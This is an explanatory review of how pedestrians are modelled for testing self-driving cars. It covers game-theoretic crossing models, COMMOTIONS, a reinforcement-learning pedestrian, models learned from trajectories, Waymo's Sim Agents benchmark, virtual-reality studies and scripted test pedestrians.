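Camara and Fox (2020) apply the game of chicken, in which two agents each try to cross the same spot as quickly as possible. The payoffs in the table below are invented. An agent gains a point by going first, both lose a point if both wait, and both lose 20 points if they collide.

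| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows | Car −1, pedestrian −1 | Car 0, pedestrian 1 |
| Car keeps going | Car 1, pedestrian 0 | Car −20, pedestrian −20 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. This game has two obvious equilibria: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian goes and the car slows. The payoffs don't determine which of the two will happen.

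There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the pedestrian crosses with probability p, the car does equally well from either choice when:

1 − 21p = −1 + p, so p = 1/11

The game is symmetrical, so the car also keeps going with probability 1/11. They collide in one encounter out of 121 and both wait in 83% of encounters, which is unlike what happens at real road crossings.

In the random equilibrium, more surprisingly, a larger collision penalty for the pedestrian makes the car more careful, but not the pedestrian. If the penalty rises from 20 points to 200, the car keeps going with probability 1/101. The pedestrian still crosses with probability 1/11, because p depends only on the car's payoffs.

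A crossing game in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) has a much more dangerous equilibrium, in which the car and the pedestrian each choose at random. In one setting, the car maintains its speed a quarter of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time. If they choose independently, then in one encounter out of eight the pedestrian walks out in front of a car that isn't slowing.

A single simultaneous choice also poorly represents an approach that lasts several seconds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) describes a "sequential chicken" model, in which both sides repeatedly choose between continuing and slowing down as they get closer. Another option is to let one side move first and the other respond. A survey, *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), describes a leader-follower model by Johora and Müller in which the pedestrian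 can continue, slow down or deviate, and the car can continue or slow down. Fixing the order of moves makes it clear who goes first, but only because the modeller has chosen the leader.

Kalantari and colleagues tested whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts by connecting a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and having 32 pairs of people negotiate crossings. They tried two sets of payoffs and solved each in two ways, with the random Nash equilibrium and with a method from behavioural game theory, which models how people with limited reasoning play. In the second method, each side samples its own options and the other side's likely preferences, and builds up evidence for what to do.

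The behavioural model predicted who went first with 70% less error than the baseline Nash model at zebra crossings and 67% less at unmarked ones. It could also predict which kind of encounter would take longest to resolve. But the researchers still had to set the payoffs themselves, including, for example, how much worse a conflict feels to whoever doesn't have priority.

### COMMOTIONS: seeing, guessing, valuing and moving

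COMMOTIONS, the careful pedestrian in the earlier zebra-crossing experiment, combines accumulation and game theory with a model of eyesight. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, built it by joining psychological theories that researchers had mostly tested separately in the laboratory. It can control a pedestrian, a driver or both. For a pedestrian, each step of the simulation runs as follows:

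1. The pedestrian gets a noisy measurement of the car's position. In one version the error is a constant angle at the eye, so distant cars are harder to place. For eyes 1.6 m above the ground, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the car by about 0.4 m at a distance of 20 m, and by 1.7 m at 40 m.
2. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements over time, gives a range of likely positions and speeds. The pedestrian acts on a random draw from that range.
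3. The pedestrian estimates how likely the driver is to go first or to give way. The estimate combines how the car has been moving with what would be best for the driver, including how the driver would respond to the pedestrian's next move.
4. The pedestrian works out the value of each possible change of speed, weighted by those probabilities.
5. The values build up over time, as in an accumulation model. The pedestrian changes speed only when the best option has beaten carrying on as before by a set margin.
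6. The change of speed takes effect as a fixed pattern of movement spread over time. The pedestrian takes account of earlier changes that are still under way.

The values in step 4 come from a simple reward for movement at speed v and acceleration a:

reward per second = k₁v − k₂v² − k₃a²

The first term rewards progress, and the other two represent effort and discomfort. At a steady pace the reward is highest when v = k₁ ÷ 2k₂, so Markkula and colleagues could set the constants to give a normal walking speed. Waiting for the car delays the pedestrian's progress, but sprinting ahead of it takes more effort. The pedestrian adds up the expected rewards for passing before the car and for passing after it, giving earlier rewards more weight, and chooses the option with the higher total.

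Hesitation in the model comes from the noise in step 1, not from an explicit rule. It arises because seeing the car as closer than it is lowers the value of walking on much more than seeing it as farther away raises it. Suppose a car is 4 s away and the pedestrian is equally likely to see it as 3 s or 5 s away. With invented values, walking on might be worth 2 points at 5 s, 1 point at 4 s and −6 points at 3 s. Walking on is then worth 1 point with perfect sight but an average of −2 with noisy sight, so the pedestrian does better to slow down and look again. When Markkula and colleagues added noise directly to the values instead of to what the pedestrian sees, walking speeds varied at random but the pedestrian didn't hesitate for the car.

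The researchers switched the model's assumptions on and off to see which were needed to reproduce five things that drivers and pedestrians do, such as pedestrians hesitating before a gap and drivers stopping well short to encourage someone to cross. A version limited to the next half second reproduced two of the five. Adding beliefs about the other person's intentions helped reproduce the hesitation but never made drivers stop short. For that, the simulated driver also had to consider the longer-term future and how the pedestrian would react to the braking. Only the full combination of assumptions reproduced all five.

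### Testing COMMOTIONS against people

Markkula and colleagues compared the model with two simulator experiments. One was apparently the two-car experiment that Tian and colleagues analysed, but this time the data included trials in which the second car braked to a stop, for a total of 7,200 trials. When the car braked, people's crossing times again had an early and a late peak. Only versions of the model with both the Kalman filter and the accumulation of evidence reproduced the two peaks.

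The other seems to be the experiment with 32 pairs of people that Kalantari and colleagues used. A pedestrian stepped up to the kerb when the driver was between 3 and 7 s away, with or without a zebra crossing. The researchers used the model to simulate both the driver and the pedestrian in the same encounters, and it predicted well how the 1,280 outcomes depended on the car's timing and who had priority.

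They did not fit the model's numbers to either set of results, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the model than a fitted match would be. But they used the two-car experiment to choose between versions of the model, so only the paired experiment was a fresh test. That test measured who went first, not how close the two came to colliding. A model could get the order right and still produce too many or too few near misses.

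Simulated individuals differ in their values for parameters such as eyesight noise and caution. Markkula and colleagues searched a grid of plausible values and kept the sets that produced sensible behaviour. None of these sets comes from measurements of a real person, and nobody knows how common each type is. Wang, Dogar and colleagues found low-PET encounters with eight of their 100 simulated individuals, but this does not imply that 8% of real people behave that way.

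Some simulated individuals also stood still even after the car had stopped for them. Markkula and colleagues left these out of the comparisons with people. They say one main cause is the way the model accumulates evidence, so the fault is in the design and not just in a few odd parameter values.

Simulating so many individuals takes a lot of computing. Wang, Dogar and colleagues ran 60 simulations for each of 100 individuals to find each one's most dangerous trigger time, a total of 6,000 runs for one road layout and one approach speed. They used CARLA's simple controller instead of Autoware because it could run large batches automatically, although it made the car less realistic.

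COMMOTIONS also models one pedestrian and one car. It keeps the calculation short by considering only two outcomes, the pedestrian passing first or second. With three cars, a pedestrian could pass before or after each one, which makes up to eight combinations, and the drivers would also react to one another. Markkula and colleagues think the framework may be general enough to handle this but call the extension "no small task". They suggest that models learned from data are a natural alternative for realistic testing across many scenarios.

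### A pedestrian that learns to cross

Wang, Ebel and colleagues relied more on training to model pedestrians crossing roads with several lanes and dozens of vehicles. They started from computational rationality, the theory that people act roughly as well as their eyesight, reactions and bodies allow. The designer specifies the limits and the goals, and reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that suits both.

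*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) describes an earlier single-car model that helps show the effect of such limits. When the simulated pedestrian had only an aversion to looming cars, it crossed more often at longer times to arrival (TTAs), but the car's speed made no difference. Adding imperfect vision made speed affect its decisions. The version with both the aversion and imperfect vision came closest to human data.

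The September 2026 model receives information about the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, if they are within 70 m. The distances are noisy, and a Kalman filter estimates each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The simulated pedestrian also has information about the crosswalk layout, its own position and speed, and the elapsed time, but not about traffic lights, other pedestrians or where a driver is looking.

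A car at 50 km/h travels 70 m, the limit of the simulated pedestrian's view, in 5 s, but the pedestrian needs almost 12 s to cross a 14 m road with four lanes. Even with perfect judgment, it could start crossing an apparently empty road and meet a fast car halfway. A person looking down a straight street would often have seen that car coming. This limit may cause some of the simulated pedestrian's evasive moves and collisions.

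The pedestrian chooses one of four actions every 0.3 s: stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or move back at 2 m/s. A change of action takes effect after a random delay averaging 0.35 s, with a standard deviation of 0.15 s. If a car does something unexpected just after the pedestrian chooses, the pedestrian typically takes about 0.65 s to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m.

Training consists of repeated attempts to cross at randomly chosen crosswalks in a CARLA town. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation gradually makes the choices that lead to higher scores more likely. The points are as follows:

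| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Colliding with a vehicle | −120 |
| Each 0.1 s that passes | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 m of a vehicle without a collision | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Moving back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

### How hesitation and turning back emerge

The pedestrian loses very little reward by pausing at the kerb. Waiting for one more decision interval (0.3 s) brings a time penalty of 0.06 points. The training also discounts future rewards by 1% per step, which takes about 0.4 points off the value of reaching the other side if a step is one decision. Being hit instead of getting across lowers the reward by 160 points, so another 0.3 s of looking is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of being hit by as little as 0.3 percentage points. It will often do so when the pedestrian's measurements are noisy.

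After the pedestrian steps out, new measurements may show that the car is closer or faster than it seemed. The pedestrian must then choose between retreating and hurrying on. Someone who has gone x metres into a 3.5 m wide lane can get out of it in x ÷ 2 seconds by moving back at 2 m/s, or in (3.5 − x) ÷ 3 seconds by running forward at 3 m/s. Retreating takes less time for the first 1.4 m, and running forward takes less time after that. A well-trained pedestrian should learn to turn back early and run on later without being given a rule for it.

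That pattern depends on numbers the designers chose. The model's pedestrian moves back at 2 m/s, much faster than its walking pace, which seems optimistic for someone stepping backwards. At 1 m/s, the switch from retreating to running would come after about 0.9 m. Wang, Ebel and colleagues are right that they didn't write a rule for retreating, but they made moving back one of only four possible actions and gave it a high speed.

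The same goes for the rewards. The penalty for coming within 3 m of a vehicle applies whether or not the vehicle is moving, so the pedestrian loses points for walking past a car that has stopped 2.5 m away to let it cross. It also loses points for standing between two lanes as cars go by, which it must do to cross lane by lane. Discounting gives the pedestrian more reason to hurry than the time penalty does. A delay of 10 s brings a direct penalty of 2 points, but discounting lowers the present value of getting across by at least 11.

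Wang, Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that part of the behaviour depends on their assumptions about rewards, and suggest removing the model's components one at a time to see what each contributes. Until someone does that, it will be hard to tell whether the pedestrian hesitates because of its human-like eyesight or because of the rewards they chose.

### Which behaviours match human data?

The researchers tested their simulated pedestrian for all ten of the regularities they had collected from studies of real crossings. They compared only four of them with human measurements, and then only the general pattern, not the exact rates or times. They checked the other six only for direction, mostly whether the behaviour became more common as traffic got denser.

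| Behaviour | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing more often at longer TTA | Human data, pattern only | Same pattern |
| Crossing more often in front of faster cars at equal TTA | Human data, pattern only | Same pattern |
| Setting off sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly | Human data, pattern only | Same pattern |
| Setting off sooner when a car stops farther back | Human data, pattern only | Same pattern |
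| Hesitating | Direction only | Odds multiplied by 11.7 per level of traffic density |
| Growing impatient | Direction only | More pedestrians have crossed after a longer wait |
| Turning back | Direction only | Odds multiplied by 2.8 per level |
| Running or stepping back from danger | Direction only | Odds multiplied by 1.1 for running and 2.3 for moving back |
| Crossing lane by lane in dense traffic | Direction only | Odds multiplied by 2.3 per level |
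| Crossing in one go in light traffic | Direction only | The mirror image of the row above |

The human data behind the top four rows are limited. The speeds and stopping distances match those in the headset experiment by Pekkanen and colleagues, so the human curves probably come from the same 20 people pressing a button.

The results for traffic density have a more serious problem. Wang, Ebel and colleagues measured density by counting the vehicles that passed near the crosswalk during a run, and a run lasts until the pedestrian gets across, is hit or runs out of time. Hesitating, turning back and crossing lane by lane all make a run longer, so more vehicles pass and the run is more likely to count as dense. Some of the link between density and these actions would therefore appear even if the pedestrian paid no attention to traffic. Counting vehicles per minute would have avoided this problem.

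The test for impatience doesn't show that pedestrians become less patient as they wait. The researchers repeatedly offered the pedestrian the same short gap and plotted the share of pedestrians who had accepted one so far. That share can't fall, and it will rise even if patience stays the same. If pedestrians have a constant 10% chance of taking each gap, 10% will have crossed after one gap, 19% after two and 27% after three. To show impatience, the researchers would need to find that the chance of taking the next gap rises among those still waiting.

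The pedestrian may well become less patient, because the run ends after 60 s, a deadline that people on a real street don't have. If it is still at the kerb then, it doesn't get the 40 points, and since elapsed time is one of its inputs, it can learn to take more risks near the end. The time penalty gives it no reason to take a gap after 40 s that it refused after 10 s, because it can't recover the seconds it has already lost.

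### New streets and new habits

On an unfamiliar map, the learned pedestrian got across in 82.1% of runs, almost the same as the 82.3% on the original map, though with somewhat more collisions. Further training on the new map raised the figure to 86.3%. This is evidence that the pedestrian had not merely memorised its training town and can cope with a new layout. It does not show that the pedestrian behaves like people in any real city, because both maps are CARLA towns with similar traffic.

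In another test, the researchers moved the model to a town with fewer, slower cars that gave way much more readily. After more training there, it ran and stepped back less often and crossed more smoothly. Wang, Ebel and colleagues present this as adapting to local traffic norms. One would expect less evasive walking where cars give way, but the researchers had no measurements from people in such a place to compare with the model's behavior.

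Because the simulated pedestrian can adapt, the same self-driving car could get different test results depending on how much experience the pedestrian has had with it. The original pedestrian trained among vehicles that never yielded to it, so it will be more cautious around a car that yields than experienced local people might be. If the tester retrains it with the car under test, it may learn that the car always stops and start walking out in front of it, much as Millard-Ball predicts people will.

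## How do models learned from recorded pedestrians work?

A model can also learn to cross the road from recordings of people. The training program adjusts the model until its movements resemble the recorded ones, so nobody has to choose rewards, reaction times or how well the pedestrian sees. Recordings contain plenty of ordinary walking but far fewer close calls, and they have no examples of how people respond to a car whose software is still in development.

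### From a recording to a moving pedestrian

These models learn from trajectories, which are lists of positions that software extracts from video or laser scans, often with ten positions per second. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a large collection of them. According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), the collection comes from 103,354 segments of 20 s each, or about 574 hours, which Waymo cuts into overlapping scenes of about 9 s. A model receives a map and the first second of a scene and must produce the next eight seconds.

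The simplest training method is imitation, or behaviour cloning. The model receives the scene at one moment and outputs the next movement, and the training program corrects it towards what the person did. A naive version fails at the kerb. Suppose half the people walk and half wait, so that after 3 s they are either 4 m out or still at the kerb. A model that minimises its average squared error will average the two positions and put the pedestrian 2 m out in the lane, although none of the people stood there.

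Generative models learn a probability for each possible movement and draw one at random. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) builds on one called SMART, which works much like a language model. Its vocabulary is a set of short template movements, made by grouping similar pieces of recorded paths. At each step it gives every template a probability, draws one for each road user and updates the scene. Because the draws are random, a pedestrian may cross in one run and wait in another that began the same way. Diffusion models instead start with random noise and refine it into paths for everyone in the scene, but Pei and colleagues consider them slow and weak at interactions.

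Small errors build up because each simulated position becomes the input for the next step. A pedestrian who drifts 1 cm towards the road in each of 80 steps ends up 0.8 m out of place, which could put them on the carriageway instead of the pavement. A model trained only on real paths has no examples of recovering from such a drift. One remedy is to train it from slightly wrong positions, by letting it run by itself and, at each step, picking whichever of its most probable movements stays closest to the recorded path.

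### When the car departs from the recording

Predicting a recorded pedestrian's path is easier than simulating a pedestrian. In a prediction test, the driver's actions are already recorded, and the model only has to predict where the pedestrian went. In closed-loop simulation, the car under test may brake later than the recorded driver or not brake at all, so the model has to generate a pedestrian's response to driving that wasn't in the recording.

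Suppose a recording shows a driver slowing down and a pedestrian crossing in front. If a tester replaces that driver with the car under test and the car doesn't slow down, a pedestrian who just replays the recording, much as HABIT's motion-captured pedestrians do, will walk into its path. Montali and colleagues warn that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than the real ones were, because they never deviate from their route. They think simple rule-based road users, by contrast, give way too readily.

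A learned pedestrian can respond to a car because the model recalculates the pedestrian's movement at every time step. But the model has learned from people moving around drivers who behaved as drivers usually do. If nearly every recorded driver slowed once someone had stepped out, the model has hardly any examples of a car that keeps coming, and it may still predict that the pedestrian will keep walking. The recordings also make it hard to separate cause from effect, so a model can reproduce a car slowing and a pedestrian stepping out without having learned which depends on the other.

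### Learning from 336 near-conflicts

Pu and colleagues trained their model on 336 close encounters from drone footage, in which the car and the pedestrian were at some point less than 5 s from colliding. Their measure of time to collision follows the curved path of a turning car. *Drone Data Analytics for Measuring Traffic Metrics at Intersections in High-Density Areas* (2024) describes the footage, more than 100 hours from eight intersections in Hohhot, China. The 336 encounters add up to 9,443 time steps of 0.1 s, so the model was trained on less than 16 minutes of real encounters between pedestrians and cars.

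Training had two stages, and a third stage produced the data set:

1. The model learned to imitate the recordings. It controls both the car and the pedestrian, and for each of them it receives six numbers at every step: speed, distance from the other and relative speed, each in two directions. It outputs an acceleration in each direction. The reward is zero if the resulting speed matches the recording and falls with the square of the difference.
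2. The researchers put the model into CARLA, where it took over from the default controllers whenever a collision was less than 5 s away. The rewards changed to −200 for a collision and +100 for reaching the destination, plus a term for keeping to realistic speeds. To stop the model forgetting what it had learned from people, they kept mixing real encounters into the training and made it learn more slowly.
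3. They ran the finished model at two simulated intersections, with pedestrians crossing in four directions at each, until they had 198,157 usable episodes. This took about 812 hours of computing.

The input leaves out many things that affect how people cross, including kerbs, crosswalks, traffic lights, the pedestrian's age and whether they have noticed the car. Unlike the first stage, the second also depends on a theory of what pedestrians want, because someone had to decide that the penalty for a collision should be twice the reward for arriving.

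The way the researchers selected episodes also distorts the data set. They kept an episode only if the pedestrian ended more than 4 m from where they started. This would usually exclude someone who stepped out, saw the car and went back to the kerb, as well as someone who waited throughout. Pu and colleagues chose not to rely on PET partly because it has no value when a pedestrian retreats and the two paths never cross, yet their filter must remove many of these retreats. A tester who used the episodes to estimate how often people turn back would get too low a figure.

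The published episodes are recordings. If a tester replays one with a different car, the pedestrian is scripted again and follows the stored path whatever that car does. To get a pedestrian that responds to the car, the tester has to run the model live.

### What an error of seven centimetres proves

To check the model, the researchers trained it on 269 of the real encounters and tested it on the other 67. They report two errors, averaged over the car and the pedestrian:

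- Average displacement error is the distance between the predicted and the real position, averaged over all time steps. It was 0.072 m.
- Final displacement error is the same distance at the last step. It was 0.142 m.

On the same 67 cases, a social-force model had an average error of 2.114 m, and the best of four other published methods had 0.821 m. Pu and colleagues had to rebuild those four from their descriptions, so some of the difference may come from the rebuilding.

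The error of 0.142 m is hard to judge because the definition of the errors doesn't specify how far ahead the model had to predict. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.14 m in a single time step of 0.1 s, so over one step the error would be no better than assuming the person stood still. Over 2.8 s, the average length of a recorded encounter, the person would walk nearly 4 m, and the same error would be excellent.

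The extra training in CARLA reduced the average error of 0.078 m by only 6 mm, which is probably less than the error in tracking a pedestrian from a drone. Still, the result suggests that simulated training with invented rewards did not make the model worse at imitating people, which was a real danger.

These errors are weak evidence of performance in new situations, because the 67 test cases come from the same footage as the 269 training cases and show the same kind of encounter, between a pedestrian and a car turning right. Training on some of the eight intersections and testing on the others would be a harder test, and testing in another city would be harder still. The two intersections in CARLA add simulated variety but no new human behaviour, because nobody recorded people there.

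Pu and colleagues argue that 336 encounters are enough because the results improved little after 200. The pedestrian's average reward rose from −7.21 with 50 encounters to −3.67 with 200, but only to −3.52 with all 336. They attribute this to how similar the encounters were. They are probably right, but that weakens their argument, because the levelling-off then shows only that more encounters of the same kind would add little. How the model would behave in other kinds of encounter remains untested. The researchers list T-junctions, roundabouts, crowds, elderly or distracted pedestrians, rain and darkness as future work.

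The experiment also didn't include a self-driving system. The simulated car and pedestrian trained together, and both lost points for a collision, so each learned to avoid a partner that was also avoiding it. Pu and colleagues suggest using the pedestrian without that car to test and train driving software. It would then meet a car that brakes at different moments from the one it trained with, and the displacement errors don't measure how well it would respond.

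### Waymo's benchmark for simulated road users

The largest public comparison of learned models of road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entrant's model receives one second of a real scene and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, moving every pedestrian, cyclist and car present at the start, including Waymo's own vehicle. Montali and colleagues give a limit of 128 road users per scene.

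Each scene has only one real outcome, so Waymo can't compare a set of real outcomes with a set of simulated ones. Instead, it estimates how likely the simulator was to produce the real outcome. For each measure, such as walking speed, the scoring program builds a histogram from the 32 simulated versions of the scene and checks how common the real value is in it. If the real pedestrian walked at 1.3 m/s and most of the simulated ones walked at about that speed, the score for speed is high. The realism score, between 0 and 1, is a weighted average of the scores for all the measures.

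The table shows the 2025 weights as Pei and colleagues list them, along with the results of their own model, SMART-R1.

| Measure | Weight | SMART-R1 | Covers pedestrians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.971 | Yes |
| Being outside the drivable area | 0.25 | 0.955 | Yes |
| Distance to the nearest road user or object | 0.10 | 0.392 | Yes |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 | No, vehicles only |
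| Speed, acceleration and turning (four measures) | 0.20 | 0.387 to 0.661 | Yes |
| Distance to the edge of the road | 0.05 | 0.682 | Yes |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 | No, vehicles only |

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 overall, which put it first when its developers submitted it in September 2025. The seven other methods in their comparison all scored at least 0.7814. A model in which everyone keeps their current speed and direction scores 0.3985, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). Waymo's *Challenges* says the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboard open.

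The leading models' scores are now so close that readers can learn almost nothing about their pedestrians from the ranking. About 61% of SMART-R1's total comes from the first two rows of the table. Real collisions are very rare, so a simulator gets nearly full marks on the first row if it produces hardly any. SMART-R1 does worst on ordinary speed, acceleration and the distance people keep from each other and from cars.

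No measure directly records which gaps pedestrians accept, either. Time to collision comes closest, but it covers only vehicles. The score does reflect whether somebody has crossed, because a pedestrian who steps off the pavement enters the drivable area. But Montali and colleagues deliberately treated the moments within a scene as interchangeable, so that simulated road users would not have to do everything at exactly the same time as the real ones. A simulated pedestrian can therefore step out 2 s too late without lowering the score much, even though that delay could turn a comfortable gap into a near miss.

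Many pedestrians don't affect the score. *RLFTSim* (2026), which describes another leading model, says that the measures cover only Waymo's vehicle and selected other road users, up to nine in total. Montali and colleagues and Pei and colleagues publish results that combine all types of road user, so a simulator that models cars very well and pedestrians poorly could rank highly.

The model can't replace a standard scripted test in which a person walks out from behind a parked van, because the rules for its scenes don't allow anyone to appear after the start. It also receives only one second of history, so its input is the same whether a pedestrian has been waiting at the kerb for half a minute or has just stopped there.

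### A perfect score for a replay

Montali and colleagues also calculated that a perfect copy of the recordings would score 0.765 under the 2023 rules, compared with 0.517 for the best entry at the time. They treat 0.765 as the practical upper limit, though later entries can exceed it because the rules have changed. Entrants can't submit such a copy because Waymo keeps what really happened next secret. But a copy is a replay, which Montali and colleagues call unrealistic once the car does something new. It gets the highest score because the benchmark compares each simulation with the recorded scene, in which the car drove as it did on the road.

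Waymo requires entrants to keep the model of the other road users separate from the model of its vehicle, so that in principle someone could plug in new driving software. The simulated vehicle also varies somewhat between the 32 versions, so the other road users have to respond to some variation. But the entrant builds that vehicle too, and entries score higher when it drives as Waymo's real vehicle did. Montali and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they hoped to test entries with driving software the entrants had never seen, which would be much closer to what a simulated pedestrian has to respond to in a safety test.

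Pei and colleagues trained SMART-R1 on the realism score itself as well as by imitation. After the model had learned from recordings, it generated whole scenes, and training made its choices more likely when a scene scored above 0.77 and less likely when it scored below. A second round of imitation then brought its behaviour closer to the recordings again. The gains were small. The collision score, for example, rose from 0.9702 to 0.9709. Training on a score also makes a higher score weaker evidence of realism in anything it doesn't measure, such as which gap in traffic a pedestrian chooses.

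A high realism score doesn't guarantee that a model will produce competent road users. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a SMART model trained on 52 days of human data with models that learned mostly by practising against copies of themselves. The SMART model had the best realism score, 0.755, but a higher collision rate. If such a model controls the pedestrians in a test, some collisions will be artefacts of the simulator, and testers will have to identify them.

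Testers also want to choose particular kinds of pedestrian, such as an impatient one. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* describes a model with adjustable behaviour, which scored 0.7145, and notes that most models at the top of the leaderboard can't be adjusted this way. For a safety test, that control could well justify giving up 0.07 points.

### Simulators that generate the video too

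The models in Waymo's challenge move boxes around a map. Some developers have also built simulators that generate camera images. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve released in 2025, produces video from several cameras at once, and its user can specify how the car moves and where the other road users are. A pedestrian placed this way may look entirely real but still follows a path the user scripted.

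A video model that generates the pedestrian's movement has the same problem as any other learned model when the car does something the training data doesn't cover. The movement is also harder to check, because someone would first have to extract the pedestrian's path from the video.

### Too few close calls

Recorded data contain few pedestrians near moving cars, and even fewer in danger. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) notes that many widely used pedestrian data sets come from campuses or other places where most traffic is on foot. At the busy Chinese junction in *IntersectioNDE* (2025), only 2.5% of the 56,578 road users were pedestrians, or about 1,400 people in 23.6 hours.

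Most recorded encounters are harmless. Pu and colleagues found that in Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in six American cities, only about a quarter of the interactions between vehicles and pedestrians came within 5 s of a collision. Even 5 s is hardly an emergency, since most people in Tian and colleagues' two-car experiment walked across in a gap of that length.

Recorded encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars are scarcer than those with human drivers. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) draws on 411 near-conflicts with automated vehicles and 2,404 with human drivers.

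Imitation makes the shortage of rare events worse, because the usual training objective gives them very little weight. If one person in a thousand freezes in the road and a model gives this half its true probability, the average training loss rises by about 0.0002. If the model instead predicts that 35% of people will cross when the true figure is 50%, the loss rises by about 0.047, over 200 times as much. Training will therefore mostly correct the error in the common decision and do little about the rare one, even though a test with this model would contain only half as many people freezing in front of the car as it should.

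Developers may also remove rare events on purpose. Montali and colleagues noticed that several entrants had designed their models to avoid collisions. This makes a simulation look better, but they point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls, so it also leaves out rare events that happen on real roads. They suggest searching real recordings for more close calls, or generating difficult starting conditions.

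### Virtual reality as a source of data

Virtual reality is another way to make up for the shortage. A person in a headset can safely stand in front of a virtual car that doesn't brake and, unlike a recording, can respond to whatever the car does. Viewers in a study by Weng and colleagues found paths produced with headsets convincing, but people may start crossing later in a headset than they would on a street.

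*Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compared how people cross in front of a self-driving car in reality and in virtual reality. The researchers used the CARLA simulator to recreate a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá, and had 18 people cross both versions. The real car, which had a backup driver, approached at 30 km/h and braked to a stop at either 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². In half of the crossings, a light on the front turned from red to green to show that the car had detected the pedestrian.

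Participants waited with their backs to the road, turned round when the car was about 40 m away, and had to take two or three steps before they could see past parked vehicles and plants. The researchers recorded how far away the car was when each person decided to cross, how long they looked at it, and how safe they felt. The table shows the strength of the evidence that people were more cautious in virtual reality. Each figure is 100% minus the p-value of a one-sided test, so figures above 95% are statistically significant.

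| Braking and signal light | Car was closer when they decided | Looked longer before deciding | Felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, light off | 99.8% | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| Harder, light off | 99.3% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
| Gentle, light on | 88.0% | 67.5% | 55.6% |
| Harder, light on | 77.6% | 33.9% | 28.1% |

With the light off, people in virtual reality let the car come closer before they committed to crossing. This counts as caution because the car was braking, so waiting gave them more time to see that it would stop. With the light on, no clear difference remained in any of the three measures. In all four conditions, though, people looked at the virtual car for longer while crossing and walked a little more slowly.

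Martín Serrano and colleagues also combined several measures into one figure for each condition, and got 99.9% and 99.7% for the two conditions with the light off. These figures are too high because the method assumes that the measures are independent, but someone who watches an approaching car for longer will almost inevitably find it closer when they decide. The result doesn't depend on the combined figures, because the distance alone is significant in both conditions.

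The headset may explain some of the caution. Half of the participants had never used virtual reality and another third had tried it once, and the picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second. Experienced users with better equipment might behave more as they do on the street. The experiment is good evidence that a gap exists, but it tested only 18 people at one crosswalk in sunny weather, which is too little to work out a general correction.

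On the real street, the car's braking affected participants' decisions more than the light did. In virtual reality, the light mattered more, perhaps because it was easier to see there. Testing such lights only in virtual reality could therefore overstate how much they help.

A pedestrian model trained on headset data would probably reproduce these differences. Most cars have no signal light, so the relevant conditions are those with the light off. In those conditions, the simulated pedestrians would wait longer for a yielding car than people do. The car under test would therefore meet fewer people stepping out early, making the test too easy.

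It is less clear how people behave in dangerous encounters, which are the reason researchers want virtual reality. The car in this comparison always stopped when people were crossing, and even its harder braking was mild. If a virtual car didn't brake, people might be as cautious as they would be with a real one, or they might take more risks because they know it can't hurt them. Researchers can't find out by repeating the experiment on a real street, because the real car would have to endanger the participants.

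## Does a useful test need a realistic pedestrian?

A test can expose a fault in driving software even if its pedestrian does something people rarely do. Estimating how often the car would hit someone is harder, because that depends on how often people do each thing and how they respond to the car. A script that gets either wrong can give a meaningless collision rate.

### What scripts do well

A scripted pedestrian does the same thing every time. If a car passes a test one week and fails it after a software update, the pedestrian can't be the reason. Two cars from different companies can also face the same pedestrian, which is one reason official track tests use dummies. If a tester uses a simulated pedestrian that reacts to the car, reusing the same random numbers makes it repeat its behavior only until the two cars drive differently. After that, the pedestrian behaves differently too,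 and one car may do better because the pedestrian was more careful around it.

Scripts also need almost no computing, and they let the tester choose the event. Muktadir (2024), in *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*, uses a real recording to illustrate why that choice matters. A car is driving at 20 mph on a four-lane one-way street when a pedestrian walks towards its lane, turns away, and then suddenly crosses in front of it. If a tester puts different driving software into this scene, the car may speed up and get past, or move to an empty lane, and the sudden crossing never happens. A simulated pedestrian who simply heads for the other side and avoids traffic may never waver.

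Muktadir attaches the pedestrian's path to the position of the car under test, so that the pedestrian wavers and crosses in front of it whatever its speed or lane. *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior* (2022) similarly argues for control over the pedestrian's behavior, and includes a crosswalk scene set up to guarantee a collision. Good drivers avoid many dangerous situations before they develop, but a car gets no credit for sensibly slowing down or changing lanes if the pedestrian follows it.

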